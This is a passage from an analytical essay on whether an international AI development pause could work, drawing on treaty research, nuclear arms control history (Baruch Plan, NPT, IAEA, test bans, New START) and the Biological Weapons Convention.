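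The studies measured things as different as torture and trade, so the team converted each result to a Z-statistic, which is the estimated effect divided by its standard error (a measure of how uncertain the estimate is). An estimate of 2 with a standard error of 1 has a Z of 2, and so does an estimate of 10 with a standard error of 5. As a rule of thumb, a Z above 2 or below -2 is unlikely to be due to chance. Z measures the strength of the evidence for an effect rather than the size of the effect, so a treaty with a small effect on many well-measured countries can have a higher Z than one with a large effect on a few.

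A review of treaties found that only those on trade and finance measurably had their intended effects. According to Nautilus' *Do International Treaties Work?*, the review covered 53 of the more than 250,000 treaties in existence. Down To Earth's *More harm than good* breaks the 53 treaties down by subject and counts how many had an enforcement mechanism.

| Subject | Treaties | With enforcement | Average effect |
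|---|---|---|---|
| Trade and finance | 20 | 9 | As intended |
| Environment | 5 | 2 | None measurable |
| Human rights, humanitarian crises, maritime issues and security | 28 | 0 | None measurable |

The finding of no measurable effect is weaker than the study's title. Poirier and Hoffman acknowledge in their brief for policymakers, *Most Existing International Treaties Do Not Work*, that many of these treaties may have failed and that others may lack good studies. A few seem to have done harm. The UN Convention on the Rights of the Child had the worst results, with more child labour and worse human rights practices in the countries that joined.

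The review contains little about security. Of the 28 treaties in the last row, Down To Earth names five that concern human rights, and at least two more must concern humanitarian and maritime matters, so at most 21 can be security treaties. The number is probably lower, because the project began as a study of health. Its published protocol, *International law’s effects on health and its social determinants*, gives six examples of policy areas to compare, none of them security.

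None of the treaties that Down To Earth or Poirier and Hoffman single out restricts a technology. The closest are the Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases and the Sofia Protocol on nitrogen oxides, which limit emissions, and both did worse than the trade treaties. The team also left out treaties between only two countries, such as the missile agreements the United States and the Soviet Union signed in the 1970s, which are the closest precedents for a bargain between Washington and Beijing.

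### What went with better results

The team compared treaties outside trade and finance on four features: transparency (sharing information), oversight (monitoring), complaint procedures, and enforcement, such as financial sanctions or expulsion. Only enforcement was associated with better results. Poirier and Hoffman conclude that new treaties on these subjects are unlikely to be worth the effort unless they include enforcement.

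Two treaties are weak evidence for that conclusion. By Down To Earth's count, only two treaties outside trade and finance had enforcement mechanisms, and both were environmental. The review therefore compares those two with 31 others, 28 of which are not about the environment. No security treaty in the sample had an enforcement mechanism, so the review provides no direct evidence on how penalties would affect a pause. Barrett's theoretical argument is better support for penalties than this comparison.

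The finding that oversight made no difference may not apply to the monitoring that a pause would depend on. Oversight under a human rights treaty mostly means a committee reading reports that governments write about themselves, which is very different from a sensor at the gate of a missile plant. The review contains little evidence on whether that kind of monitoring works.

Treaties negotiated through economic bodies, such as the World Trade Organization (WTO), had measurable effects, but those negotiated through UN agencies did not. Effects also tended to be smaller when more countries took part in the negotiations. Poirier and Hoffman suggest that negotiating by consensus weakens a treaty's text because each additional country has objections to accommodate. That would be a reason to start a pause with a few states. However, trade treaties nearly always come from economic bodies, so the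 difference between economic bodies and UN agencies may have more to do with the treaties' subjects than with the forum.

Oddly, the effects were largest when researchers measured them from the date of signing, much smaller from ratification, and absent from the date the treaty took legal force. The researchers attribute this to governments influencing one another during negotiations, which they think matters more than the later legal duty. If so, talks on a pause could do some good even if the treaty never took effect. Another explanation is that governments sign when they have already decided to change, in which case the treaty doesn't cause the change.

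### Who joins

Selection effects make these explanations hard to tell apart. Suppose 50 of 100 states have a strong interest in some weapon, and half of those will try to build it. The other 50 have little interest, and one in ten of them will try. Now suppose a treaty bans the weapon but doesn't change any state's behavior, and mostly states with little interest join.

| States that try to build the weapon | Members | Non-members |
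|---|---|---|
| Little interest | 4 of 40 | 1 of 10 |
| Strong interest | 5 of 10 | 20 of 40 |
| **All** | **9 of 50** | **21 of 50** |

Overall, 18 per cent of members try to build the weapon, compared with 42 per cent of non-members. The treaty appears to have cut the rate by more than half, although it had no effect. Within each row, members and non-members try at the same rate, so a researcher who could observe each state's interest would not make this mistake.

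The error can also make a useful treaty look slightly harmful. Suppose the treaty does work, and halves the rate among strongly interested members from 50 to 25 per cent. But this time it attracts 40 strongly interested states, perhaps under pressure from allies, and only 10 others. Then 11 of the 50 members try to build the weapon (10 strongly interested states and 1 other), compared with 9 of the 50 non-members (5 strongly interested states and 4 others). Something like this may explain the strange results on children's rights, since Poirier and Hoffman themselves suspect that repressive governments sign human rights treaties for the diplomatic rewards.

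Political scientists have argued over how much of the apparent effect of treaties is due to selection. Von Stein (2005), in *Do Treaties Constrain or Screen?*, pointed out that the conditions under which states sign a treaty may also explain their good behaviour afterwards. Simmons and Hopkins (2005), in *The Constraining Power of International Treaties*, accepted the problem but replied that a treaty can both screen and constrain. Their reply is logically sound. In the second example above, the treaty stopped ten states, and knowing exactly who joined and why would not change that.

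The usual remedy is to control statistically for whatever affects both whether states join and how they behave, but this often fails. In *Do We Really Know the WTO Cures Cancer?*, Chaudoin, Hays and Hicks (2016) took 94 statistical models from 16 studies and tested whether membership of the WTO or its predecessor, the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), appeared to affect outcomes that had little or nothing to do with it. At the usual significance level, about 5 per cent of the tests should have shown an effect by chance, but 34 per cent did. Tests using membership of a convention on trade in endangered species produced a similar rate of false positives.

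This weakens some of the most encouraging findings in Hoffman's review. Two of the largest benefits were less child labour and easier migration in countries that joined GATT, an agreement about tariffs. Trade may have brought those benefits, but Chaudoin and colleagues found similar effects where there was probably no real effect. The evidence for the trade treaty exception is stronger when the outcome is trade itself. *Does the WTO Promote Trade?* pools 2,547 estimates from 71 papers and finds a positive effect on average, although the estimates vary widely and some are negative.

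Chilton and Posner (2018) note in *Treaties and Human Rights* that a country's repression score and treaty membership change little from year to year. Thirty yearly records from one country therefore contain much less information than thirty separate cases, and human rights researchers who overlook this will find effects that are not there. On Chilton and Posner's view, Hoffman's human rights results may be too favourable to treaties, though repressive governments choosing to join treaties would bias the results the other way. Pooling studies does not remove these biases, because averaging cancels random errors but not any bias the studies share.

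### The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) restricts a dangerous technology. *Statistically Identifying the NPT's Effect on Nuclear Proliferation*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, covers 13 statistical studies of the treaty. Six found that members were less likely to seek or acquire nuclear weapons, and seven found mixed results or no clear relationship.

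Some members never wanted nuclear weapons, so they gave up nothing by joining. Others wanted them but joined because allies pressed them or because they needed help with civilian nuclear power, and inspectors then made it harder to build weapons. In a third group, one government joined and a later one regretted it, but leaving would have meant expelling the inspectors and so revealing its plans. The treaty restrains only the last two groups, and researchers cannot observe which group a country belongs to, because any government that wants nuclear weapons has good reason to hide it.

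Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to get round this in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). Their method had three steps:

1. They estimated how likely each country was to ratify the treaty, given its circumstances in a particular year.
2. They paired cases that looked very similar, including in that likelihood, except that one country was a member that year and the other was not.
3. They compared how often the members and the non-members in this matched set pursued nuclear weapons.

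They were trying to compare states within a row of the invented example. They estimated that non-members had a 6.65 per cent chance of pursuing nuclear weapons in a given year, compared with 1.14 per cent for members. Members were also less likely to acquire them.

A gap of nearly six to one is large, but matching only removes differences that researchers can measure. If a government's secret wish for the bomb affected both whether it joined the treaty and what it did next, some of the gap comes from that wish. Fuhrmann and Lupu acknowledged this and calculated that a hidden factor would need to have quite a strong effect to reverse their finding. Reclassifying a handful of cases can also change the results, because few countries have sought nuclear weapons, their programmes were secret, and historians disagree about when some of them began. CSIS calls the estimate the most credible so far,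 but adds that statistics may never settle the question.

Matching also measures the effect of joining, not the effect of the treaty's existence. If the treaty made a whole region safer, countries that hadn't joined would also have less reason to build a bomb, and comparing them with members would miss that benefit.

Even if the estimate is exactly right, it covers only states that had no nuclear weapons when they joined. The treaty let the five countries that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs. The estimate is therefore good evidence that powerful states can hold back weaker ones with inspections, pressure and civilian technology. It supports the idea that the United States and China could bring other countries into an AI pause once the two had agreed on one. It does not show whether those two would restrain themselves, because it does not measure the treaty's effect on the five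 nuclear powers.

### Peacekeepers and vetoes

Peacekeeping is the part of the UN's security work that researchers can measure best, because there have been many civil wars, the UN sent peacekeepers after only some of them, and a return to war is easy to observe. Walter, Howard and Fortna (2020), in *The Extraordinary Relationship between Peacekeeping and Peace*, reviewed the many statistical studies and judged the link between peacekeepers and reduced violence so strong that researchers should stop asking whether peacekeeping works and ask how, when and why. Page Fortna told Legatis (2011), in *Warts and All, Peacekeeping Works*, that a country with peacekeepers is about half as likely to return to war as one without them.

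Selection bias matters here too, but it probably makes peacekeeping look worse than it is, because the UN tends to send troops to the harder cases, where peace is already fragile. The missions did this well despite being, in Fortna's description, underfunded, understaffed and unsure of their orders. *Peacekeeping*, an article in the Yale Journal of International Affairs, however, questions whether stopping the fighting helps the parties reach a lasting settlement, and suggests that it may get in the way. A pause on AI could have a similar weakness if it removed the pressure to agree on what should follow.

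Peacekeepers work partly by making a return to war less attractive and partly by easing each side's fears about what the other intends. Keohane and Martin expect institutions to ease such fears, and a monitoring body would do the same for two governments that each feared the other was training a forbidden model. The record of peacekeeping therefore supports the idea that outsiders can help maintain a truce between enemies.

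Fortna's research offers much less evidence on whether the UN could restrain a great power. Her statistics come from civil wars, and the armies and rebels in most of them were far weaker than the governments on the Security Council, which could offer aid, threaten sanctions and send troops. Nobody is in a position to do that to the United States or China. Peacekeepers also usually arrive after the parties have fought and agreed to stop, whereas the parties to an AI pause would have to agree before they had seen harm comparable to a war from continuing.

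Vetoes are a more relevant measure when the great powers' own interests are at stake. The five permanent members had cast 320 by April 2026, according to *Overview of vetoes cast from 1946 to present* (2026). Sixty of those, mostly Soviet vetoes in the early years, only kept countries from joining the UN. *Five members belonging to the Non-Aligned Movement*, on the same website, recommends adjusting for them. On peace and security, the Soviet Union and Russia have cast 105 vetoes, the United States 87, the United Kingdom 30, China 20 and France 18.

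The deadlock has got worse. Security Council Report's *Living with the Veto* (2026) shows that permanent members vetoed 30 draft resolutions in the 25 years from 1990 to 2014 and 37 in the next ten years, roughly tripling the annual rate. Britain and France have not cast a veto since the Cold War was ending, so the recent vetoes all come from the United States, Russia and China, the three countries with the greatest military power. Many of these vetoes protected an ally. Russia has vetoed 18 drafts on Syria since 2011, and the United States most often uses its veto for Israel.

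The number of vetoes is a poor measure of how often the Council fails. Diplomats often abandon a draft when they expect a veto, and they sometimes force a vote they know they will lose, to embarrass the country that blocks it. The Council's founders foresaw that the veto could stop it from acting. At the conference that wrote the Charter in 1945, the great powers said they could not be expected to take on such serious duties because of a decision they had not agreed to. When smaller countries objected, the American senator Tom Connally told them they could go home and report that they had defeated the veto, but also that they had torn up the Charter, and he ripped up his own copy.

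### From an average to one treaty

An average effect can be a poor prediction for a single treaty, even when it is estimated very precisely. If half of all treaties reduced the harm they address by 40 per cent and the other half increased it by 40 per cent, the average effect would be zero, but the next treaty would be certain to have a large effect in one direction or the other. Hoffman's average for security treaties has the same limitation, and it is also not very precise.

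An average can still be a starting point for a forecast, but the forecast depends on which average one picks. Someone who compares an AI pause to UN treaties in general will start by expecting an effect near zero, while someone who compares it to nuclear non-proliferation will start by expecting a large one. Someone who compares it to a truce with outside monitors will expect the monitors to halve the risk of a relapse. An AI pause resembles each of these in some ways, and no formula determines how much weight to give each resemblance.

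These studies also cannot test the sceptics' main forecast, that states will never agree to a serious pause, because researchers can only evaluate treaties that exist. Negotiations that collapsed or never started are missing from the data, which makes the record look better than it is. On the other hand, Downs and colleagues' point about shallow treaties means that some of the findings of no effect may come from agreements that required almost nothing, and those findings are poor evidence about an agreement that required a great deal.

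The statistics give the most reason to doubt that a pause would work if nearly 200 governments negotiated it by consensus and it had no penalties for cheating. They are much less informative about a deal in which two or three leading powers give up something they want and inspect one another, because there have been too few such deals to calculate a reliable average.

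## Nuclear weapons: attempts at control since 1946

Most deals in which leading powers gave up something they wanted and let a rival verify compliance have been about nuclear weapons. The UN General Assembly's first resolution, passed in January 1946, created a commission on controlling atomic energy. That June the United States, then the only country with the bomb, officially offered to give it up.

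### The Baruch Plan

The offer grew out of a report by consultants under J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. As Zaidi and Dafoe recount in *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), the consultants doubted that inspectors could police national atomic programmes, so they proposed that no nation should run a dangerous programme of its own. A UN authority would own the world's uranium mines and every plant that could make bomb material. States could keep power stations, which the authority would fuel. The authority would also spread its plants among several countries, so that if the scheme collapsed and each country seized the plants on its soil, none would get far ahead.

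President Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a financier whom Congress trusted, to present this plan. Baruch did not want to be a "messenger boy" for someone else's plan, and he changed it to return mining to private industry and require swift punishment for violators. The Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, responded with his own plan five days after Baruch presented it.

| | Baruch Plan | Gromyko Plan |
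|---|---|---|
| **Early step** | A survey of Soviet resources | Destruction of all atomic bombs within three months |
| **Dangerous plants** | A UN authority runs them | States keep them and promise not to make bombs |
| **Violators** | Face punishment, possibly atomic attack | Face penalties under their own country's laws |
| **Security Council veto** | Abolished for atomic matters | Kept |

Each plan required the other side to give up its advantage first. Under Baruch's, the United States would surrender its bombs last, and it could withdraw after the survey knowing roughly which Soviet sites to target. Truman's commerce secretary, Henry Wallace, complained that the Soviets had only two bargaining advantages, their secrecy about their progress and about their uranium. Washington wanted them to give up both before it decided whether to continue. Gromyko's plan was just as unacceptable to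 the Americans, who would have had to disarm before anyone could check on the Soviet Union.

Baruch spent much of his effort on the Security Council veto, which mattered less. His critics pointed out that if a great power broke the agreement, the only serious penalty would be war, and a veto cannot stop other states from going to war. Similarly, a veto would not stop the United States or China from resuming AI development if the other cheated on a pause.

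In December 1946 ten members of the commission voted for Baruch's plan, but the Soviet Union and Poland abstained and the plan failed. Zaidi and Dafoe think it would have failed even with better diplomacy. By mid-1946 the American and Soviet governments were negotiating mainly for propaganda. Stalin had committed himself to building a bomb and did not want foreign inspectors in the country. Many American officials expected their monopoly to last, although two of the government's senior science advisers had warned in 1944 that others could catch up within four years. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after Hiroshima.

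This case strongly supports the sceptics. The danger was obvious, a terrible war had just ended, and the leading power officially supported the plan, but the two sides never came close to agreement. According to *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (2025), people who study AI governance also tend to treat the episode as a warning, though some have revived the idea of an international authority.

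Some differences make AI harder to control. No AI disaster has yet frightened people as Hiroshima did. Once a state has enough nuclear weapons to survive an attack and retaliate, additional ones add much less value, while AI has no obvious plateau. But the United States and China are only months apart in AI, much closer than the two sides in the nuclear talks, only one of which had the bomb. Zaidi and Dafoe list equal strength among the few things that might have saved those talks, because equals can trade like for like.

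### The non-proliferation bargain

The world had fewer than 20 atomic bombs in 1947 and more than 10,000 by 1959. Governments turned to smaller goals, and in 1957 they founded the IAEA to promote civilian nuclear power and check that nobody diverted it to weapons. The Non-Proliferation Treaty, which now has 191 parties, took effect in 1970. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them, states with them promise to pursue disarmament, and all may use nuclear energy for peaceful purposes (United Nations, 2026).

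The bargain required much more of some countries than of others, which helps explain how it came about. Sweden, which had seriously considered building a bomb, had to give up that option, while the United States and the Soviet Union, which drafted most of the agreement, kept their arsenals.

IAEA safeguards, the checks that go with the treaty, work roughly like this:

1. A state declares its nuclear material and gives the agency the designs of its plants.
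2. Each plant keeps accounts of its material, much as a bank does of its money.
3. Inspectors compare the accounts with what they find. They weigh and sample material, and leave seals and cameras behind to cover the time between visits.
4. The agency draws a conclusion about each state. If its board, made up of 35 countries, finds that a state has not complied, it must report this to the Security Council.

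The accounting in the second step uses a simple sum:

missing material = (opening stock + receipts) − (shipments + closing stock).

A plant that starts with 100 kg of plutonium, receives 50 kg, ships 60 kg and ends with 89 kg is missing 1 kg. The IAEA assumes that about 8 kg is enough for a bomb, so this accounting works well at a small plant. At a plant that handles 8,000 kg a year, a measurement error of 1 per cent is 80 kg, enough for ten bombs, so inspectors also need seals and cameras.

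The IAEA's inspection operation is large but not enormous. Its inspectors spent more than 14,000 days in the field in 2025 and visited over 1,400 facilities, according to Yeni Şafak's *IAEA urges Iran to grant nuclear inspectors immediate access*. An AI inspectorate would have fewer sites to visit if it watched only the largest data centres, but no check equivalent to weighing plutonium exists yet for AI.

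### Nine nuclear states instead of 25

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he was haunted by the possibility that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. More than sixty years later, nine countries have them: the five that the Non-Proliferation Treaty recognises, plus India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them before joining the treaty in 1991.

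The gap between 25 and nine probably exaggerates what the controls achieved. Forecasters at the time mostly counted the countries that would be able to build a bomb and assumed many would want one. Kennedy was also arguing for a test ban, which gave him a reason to emphasise the worst case.

Still, several governments that wanted the bomb stopped pursuing it, and scholars disagree about why. Defenders of the treaty point out that no country that joined it without nuclear weapons has tested one while a member. The three newcomers besides North Korea never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal before its first test. Fuhrmann and Lupu's estimate also favours the treaty, though the reservations about selection apply to it.

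Others credit alliances. West Germany and Japan could have built bombs, but both had an American promise of protection, which gave them most of what a bomb would have. Where the promise was not enough, Washington used threats. In the mid-1970s, when South Korea was trying to buy a French plant for extracting plutonium, Washington told it that the whole security relationship was at stake, and Seoul dropped the purchase. In 1988, after a Taiwanese nuclear engineer who had been informing the CIA fled to the United States, Washington made Taiwan close a reactor. Taiwan had ratified the treaty in 1970, but membership alone had not stopped it from pursuing a bomb.

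Cost and doubts about the usefulness of nuclear weapons also mattered. Sweden's armed forces came to see that a bomb would use up money they wanted for aircraft and other weapons.

These explanations are hard to separate because all of them often applied to the same country at once. South Korea, for example, ratified the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1975 under pressure from the United States, which it depended on for protection. The treaty probably mattered mainly as a tool for states that were already willing to apply pressure, because it gave them a standard to cite and information from inspectors.

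### Iraq, North Korea and Iran

Iraq is one of the three treaty members that have tested it hardest. Through the 1980s inspectors visited Iraq's main nuclear site regularly and found the declared material in order. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, inspectors with much stronger powers discovered a large secret weapons programme, part of it in other buildings on the same site. The earlier inspectors had no right to look for what Iraq had not declared. The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement under which states accept visits to undeclared places. In early 2003 its inspectors correctly reported no sign that Iraq had revived the programme, but the United States still invaded.

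Detection worked better in North Korea. In 1992 the government declared that it had extracted a tiny amount of plutonium once. Inspectors analysed samples and found evidence that it had done so several times, so it probably had more plutonium than it had declared. They asked to see two waste sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty. The Security Council, with China abstaining, only asked it to reconsider.

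The United States then made its own deal with North Korea, which froze its plutonium plants from 1994 in return for fuel oil and the promise of two power reactors. Inspectors stayed on site, and the verified pause at those plants held for eight years. It collapsed in 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of enriching uranium elsewhere. North Korea left the treaty, then tested a bomb in 2006, and the sanctions that followed did not make it give up its weapons. In 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that reported on violations of those sanctions.

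In 2015 Iran agreed with the five permanent members of the Security Council, Germany and the European Union to limit its uranium enrichment and accept unusually close inspection in return for relief from sanctions. Under the deal, Russia and China could not use their vetoes to stop UN sanctions from returning. If any of the original parties complained of a serious breach, the sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could veto that resolution.

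The IAEA reported that Iran was complying with the nuclear deal, but the United States left it in 2018, and Iran gradually abandoned the limits. By June 2025 Iran had an estimated 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60 per cent. That stockpile contained about 265 kg of the fissile isotope uranium-235, more than ten times what the IAEA counts as enough for one bomb.

On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations over suspected nuclear activities at undeclared sites, by 19 votes to three with 11 abstentions, MyJoyOnline reported. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States joined in. Inspectors had been due to visit an enrichment facility in Isfahan on the day Israel attacked, but they never got there. Iran had only just declared the facility, and according to Libnanews' *Iran* (2026) the IAEA still does not know exactly where it is.

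Britain, France and Germany used the 2015 mechanism to restore UN sanctions in September 2025, though Russia and China dispute that this was lawful. Reporting Iran to the Security Council took longer. The board is legally required to report a finding of non-compliance, but it put this off at five meetings to give Iran more time, as the four sponsoring governments admitted in the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026). It voted to report Iran in September 2026, fifteen months after the finding and six months into a second war. By then the Council could add little. In *IAEA Refers Iran's Nuclear File to UN Security Council* (2026), FDD did not expect Russia or China to support new penalties.

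Inspectors made near-daily visits to Iranian facilities before the first attacks. Since then they have visited the Bushehr power plant and, for a time, some other sites that the attackers had spared, but they have not seen the stockpile. In November 2026 the agency said it could not rule out that Iran had diverted material, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked*. This does not prove that Iran has a bomb. Iran says it will not allow regular monitoring under present circumstances. In Tehran Times' *130 Iranian lawmakers call for legal process to withdraw from NPT*, the lawmakers argue that inspections brought Iran no security and helped its enemies identify targets. The foreign ministry said in late November that Iran was still a member of the NPT, according to Профиль's *Парламент Ирана готов срочно оформить выход страны из Договора о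 нераспространении* (2026).

The lawmakers have an obvious interest in saying so, and Iran had failed for years to explain the uranium traces that inspectors found. But Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts their complaint, and other governments will have noticed that military action twice followed an IAEA finding. A monitored AI pause would need a register of every large data centre, which a hostile government could use to choose targets.

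### Stopping the tests

The nuclear test moratorium of 1958 is the nearest precedent for a pause, because states that wanted to keep developing a weapon agreed to stop testing it. That autumn the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union halted their tests while they negotiated a permanent ban in Geneva. They did so without a treaty, inspectors or a common end date.

The halt lasted almost three years. France, which had promised nothing, tested its first bomb in February 1960. At the end of August 1961 the Soviet Union announced that it would resume testing, and it did so within days. It set off more than 50 bombs before the end of the year, including the largest in history. Such a series takes months to prepare, so the Soviets must have been getting ready while they were still observing the halt. The Americans carried out an underground test within two weeks but did not begin a major series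 in the atmosphere until the following April. Kennedy said afterwards that the United States would never again offer a moratorium without inspection.

The nuclear testing moratorium of 1958 to 1961 gives reasons for both hope and doubt about a pause on AI. The United States, Britain and the Soviet Union stopped testing for nearly three years without a treaty, each relying on the others' restraint. At the pace recently measured by METR, a group that evaluates AI models, the length of the tasks AI can handle would double about eight times in such a period. But the Soviet Union secretly prepared to resume testing and came out ahead. An AI developer could prepare even more easily, by buying chips and improving its methods during the pause.

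Negotiations for a permanent ban on nuclear tests stalled over underground tests. Seismologists could not always distinguish them from earthquakes, and the United States and the Soviet Union could not agree on how many inspections a year were needed to settle doubtful cases. In July 1963 they set underground tests aside and, in less than two weeks, finished a treaty banning tests everywhere else. It needed no inspectors because fallout would reveal violations. The treaty reduced fallout enormously but did little to slow the arms race, because states moved their tests underground. The United States tested more bombs underground after 1963 than it had exploded in all the years before. A cap on the size of AI training runs could likewise do little to slow AI development if developers put their effort into getting more out of smaller runs.

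The treaty banning all nuclear tests dates from 1996, after the Cold War, but it has not taken effect. It still lacks nine of the 44 ratifications it needs, according to Associated Press' *Head of organization overseeing nuclear test ban treaty issues warning* (2026). The United States, China, Iran, Egypt and Israel signed but never ratified it; India, Pakistan and North Korea never signed; and Russia withdrew its ratification in 2023. Support elsewhere is almost universal, with 179 ratifications, according to Коммерсантъ's *Договор, не испытанный временем* (2026).

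Nuclear testing has nearly stopped, even though the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty has never taken effect. States carried out over 2,000 tests in the half-century before the treaty, about 40 a year, and fewer than a dozen in the thirty years since. Only North Korea has openly tested in this century. The worldwide sensor network built for the treaty detected even North Korea's first test, which had a yield of less than a kiloton.

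The great powers surely stopped testing partly because they had already learned most of what they could learn from tests. The United States had conducted more than 1,000 and could use computers to maintain its weapons. This explanation makes the ban a weaker precedent for a technology that is still improving quickly, but it does not fit India, which has tested only a handful of bombs. India has not tested since 1998, even though some of its own weapons scientists have said that the hydrogen bomb it tested that year partly failed, which would be a strong reason to try again.

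The restraint now looks less secure. Late in 2025 President Trump accused Russia and China of secret tests, which they deny, and said he had told the Defense Department to start testing "on an equal basis". Russia replied that it would test only if the United States did so first. As in the stag hunt, each side holds back only as long as it expects the other to. The accusations are hard to settle because the monitoring network can detect small explosions but not very small ones. Parties to an AI pause would have similar arguments about projects just below the limit.

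### Caps on the largest arsenals

The two superpowers also negotiated limits on their weapons without the UN. The first agreement, SALT I in 1972, limited missile launchers. The last, New START, was signed in 2010 and allowed each side 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. The world's stock of warheads rose to about 70,000 in the mid-1980s and then fell to roughly 12,000. The end of the Cold War made much of the decline possible, but the treaties let each side see that the other was also cutting.

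New START expired in February 2026, leaving the United States and Russia without a binding limit on their nuclear arsenals for the first time in over fifty years. Inspections had stopped in 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed, and Putin had suspended Russia's participation in 2023 (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin says Russia and U.S. agree quick arms talks needed*, 2026). Both governments said they were still keeping to the treaty's limits (Fox News, *No limits, no inspections*, 2026), and Putin offered to continue for another year if the United States did the same. Trump ignored the offer because he wants a treaty that includes China, whose arsenal has grown to over 600 warheads. China refuses on the grounds that it has far fewer than the other two.

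An AI pause between the United States and China could break down for the same reason. An agreement between the two leading countries lasts only while no other country matters much, and a country that is catching up has little reason to accept a cap below the leaders' level.

In November 2026 Trump, Xi and Putin jointly declared that a nuclear war "cannot be won and must never be fought", repeating Reagan and Gorbachev's words from 1985. They promised a dialogue on nuclear risks but set no date and announced no arms talks, according to The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). Mint's *Trump, Xi and Putin revive Reagan-Gorbachev nuclear pledge* credits the 1985 statement with helping to prepare the treaties of 1987 and 1991, so such declarations may have some value. But Reagan and Gorbachev were already negotiating, and Putin remarked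 that nobody would be forced to carry out the new declaration.

The wider treaty is also under strain. Its members meet about every five years to review it, and in May 2026 they failed for the third time in a row to agree on a final document. They last agreed on one in 2010, according to Jiji Press' *NPT Review Conference Ends without Final Document* (2026). The main obstacle was a paragraph on Iran's non-compliance. When the chairman asked for agreement at least on improving the review process, Russia, China and Iran blocked that too, according to Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026). The treaty's obligations and inspections continue even when its members cannot agree on a document.

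### Do treaties bind only the honest?

Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, argues that a century of arms control agreements shows the United States should expect little from them. She argues that Washington follows treaties to the letter and even cancels programmes that might violate their spirit, while its adversaries ignore them when they become inconvenient. The Soviet Union greatly increased its number of nuclear warheads after the 1972 agreements. After the Cold War, the United States stopped testing and let its weapons industry shrink, but China and Russia did not do the same. Keith Payne adds in the foreword that treaties follow good relations and do not create them, which would make a pause hardest to reach between the rivals who most need one.

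The Soviet Union built a large radar in Siberia that the 1972 treaty on missile defences prohibited, and Russia later tested a missile that the 1987 treaty banned. Some other agreements were kept but restricted little. SALT I limited launchers but not the number of warheads on each missile, and the United States had begun putting several on a single missile in 1970. When a treaty required deep cuts and provided for inspections, the Soviets carried it out. Under the 1987 treaty they destroyed 1,846 missiles, more than twice as many as the Americans.

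The United States has not always been the last to leave an agreement. It abandoned the Iran deal while inspectors were reporting that Iran complied. Good relations are not always necessary for an agreement either. The 1963 test ban came nine months after the Cuban missile crisis, and Nixon signed SALT I while American aircraft were bombing North Vietnam, a Soviet ally. Dodge doesn't reject all negotiation. She recommends a team inside the government to argue against each proposed deal, which would be sensible for an AI pause too.

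A country that keeps to a treaty can also leave if the other side cheats. American satellites found the Siberian radar in 1983, and the Soviets eventually admitted the violation and tore it down. The dispute over the missile lasted longer. By the American account, Russia began testing it in 2008. Washington made the accusation public in 2014 and left the treaty in 2019. The United States could safely wait eleven years because one new type of missile made little difference between two countries with thousands of warheads each. In AI, a year of undetected cheating could put the cheater well ahead.

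## Chemical, biological and autonomous weapons

Inspectors can count and weigh the scarce material at a nuclear plant, but they have much less to measure when the weapon is a germ, a gas or a computer program. Governments agreed to ban biological weapons in 1972 without providing for inspections. Their 1993 ban on chemical weapons included very thorough inspections. Since 2014 they have been discussing autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human approving each strike, but they have not agreed on a treaty.

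### Biological weapons

President Nixon closed the American biological weapons programme in 1969. His advisers considered germs slow and unpredictable in battle, and the United States had nuclear weapons to deter attacks. Members of the Biological Weapons Convention promise never to develop, produce or stockpile germs or toxins beyond what peaceful purposes justify, but no inspectors check that they comply. A member that suspects another of breaking this promise can complain to the Security Council, where the accused state or an ally may have a veto.

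The Soviet Union helped write the convention and greatly expanded its own biological weapons programme soon after signing it. A network of supposedly civilian institutes called Biopreparat worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox, and the programme as a whole eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed tainted meat, an explanation that some respected Western scientists found plausible. Western governments learned the scale of the programme only in 1989, when Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of one of the institutes, defected to Britain.

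Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who later moved to the United States, recalled that he and his colleagues assumed the Americans were cheating too. Inspections might have helped even without catching anyone, because they could have shown Moscow that the American weapons plants had closed.

From 1995, negotiators in Geneva worked on a verification protocol for the Biological Weapons Convention. It would have required states to declare their most sensitive laboratories and plants, receive occasional visits, and accept investigations when another member accused them. In July 2001 the Bush administration rejected the draft, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose defence and commercial secrets. Six weeks later *The New York Times* revealed that American agencies had secretly built a small germ plant from commercial parts to learn whether terrorists could do the same.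 The administration may also have rejected the draft to keep this project secret. That December the United States tried to end the negotiators' mandate, and the talks on the protocol never resumed.

The administration had reason to doubt that the protocol would catch cheats. After the Gulf War of 1991, UN inspectors in Iraq had far greater powers than the protocol would have given anyone, and they still needed four years to make the government admit that it had produced biological weapons. Trade records helped them more than searching buildings. The records showed that Iraq had imported about 40 tonnes of nutrient for growing bacteria, many times what its hospitals could need. This is encouraging for people who hope to police AI by tracking chip sales.

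Members are still discussing how to strengthen the Biological Weapons Convention. A working group met in August 2026 and had only five days of negotiation left to finish its recommendations for a 2027 review conference, according to the Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026). Verification is one of seven subjects on the group's agenda. Delegates made progress on a system for reviewing new science but remained divided over how far states may restrict exports of biological materials and know-how. The convention has a permanent staff of about four, while the inspectorate for chemical weapons employs around 500.

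### Chemical weapons

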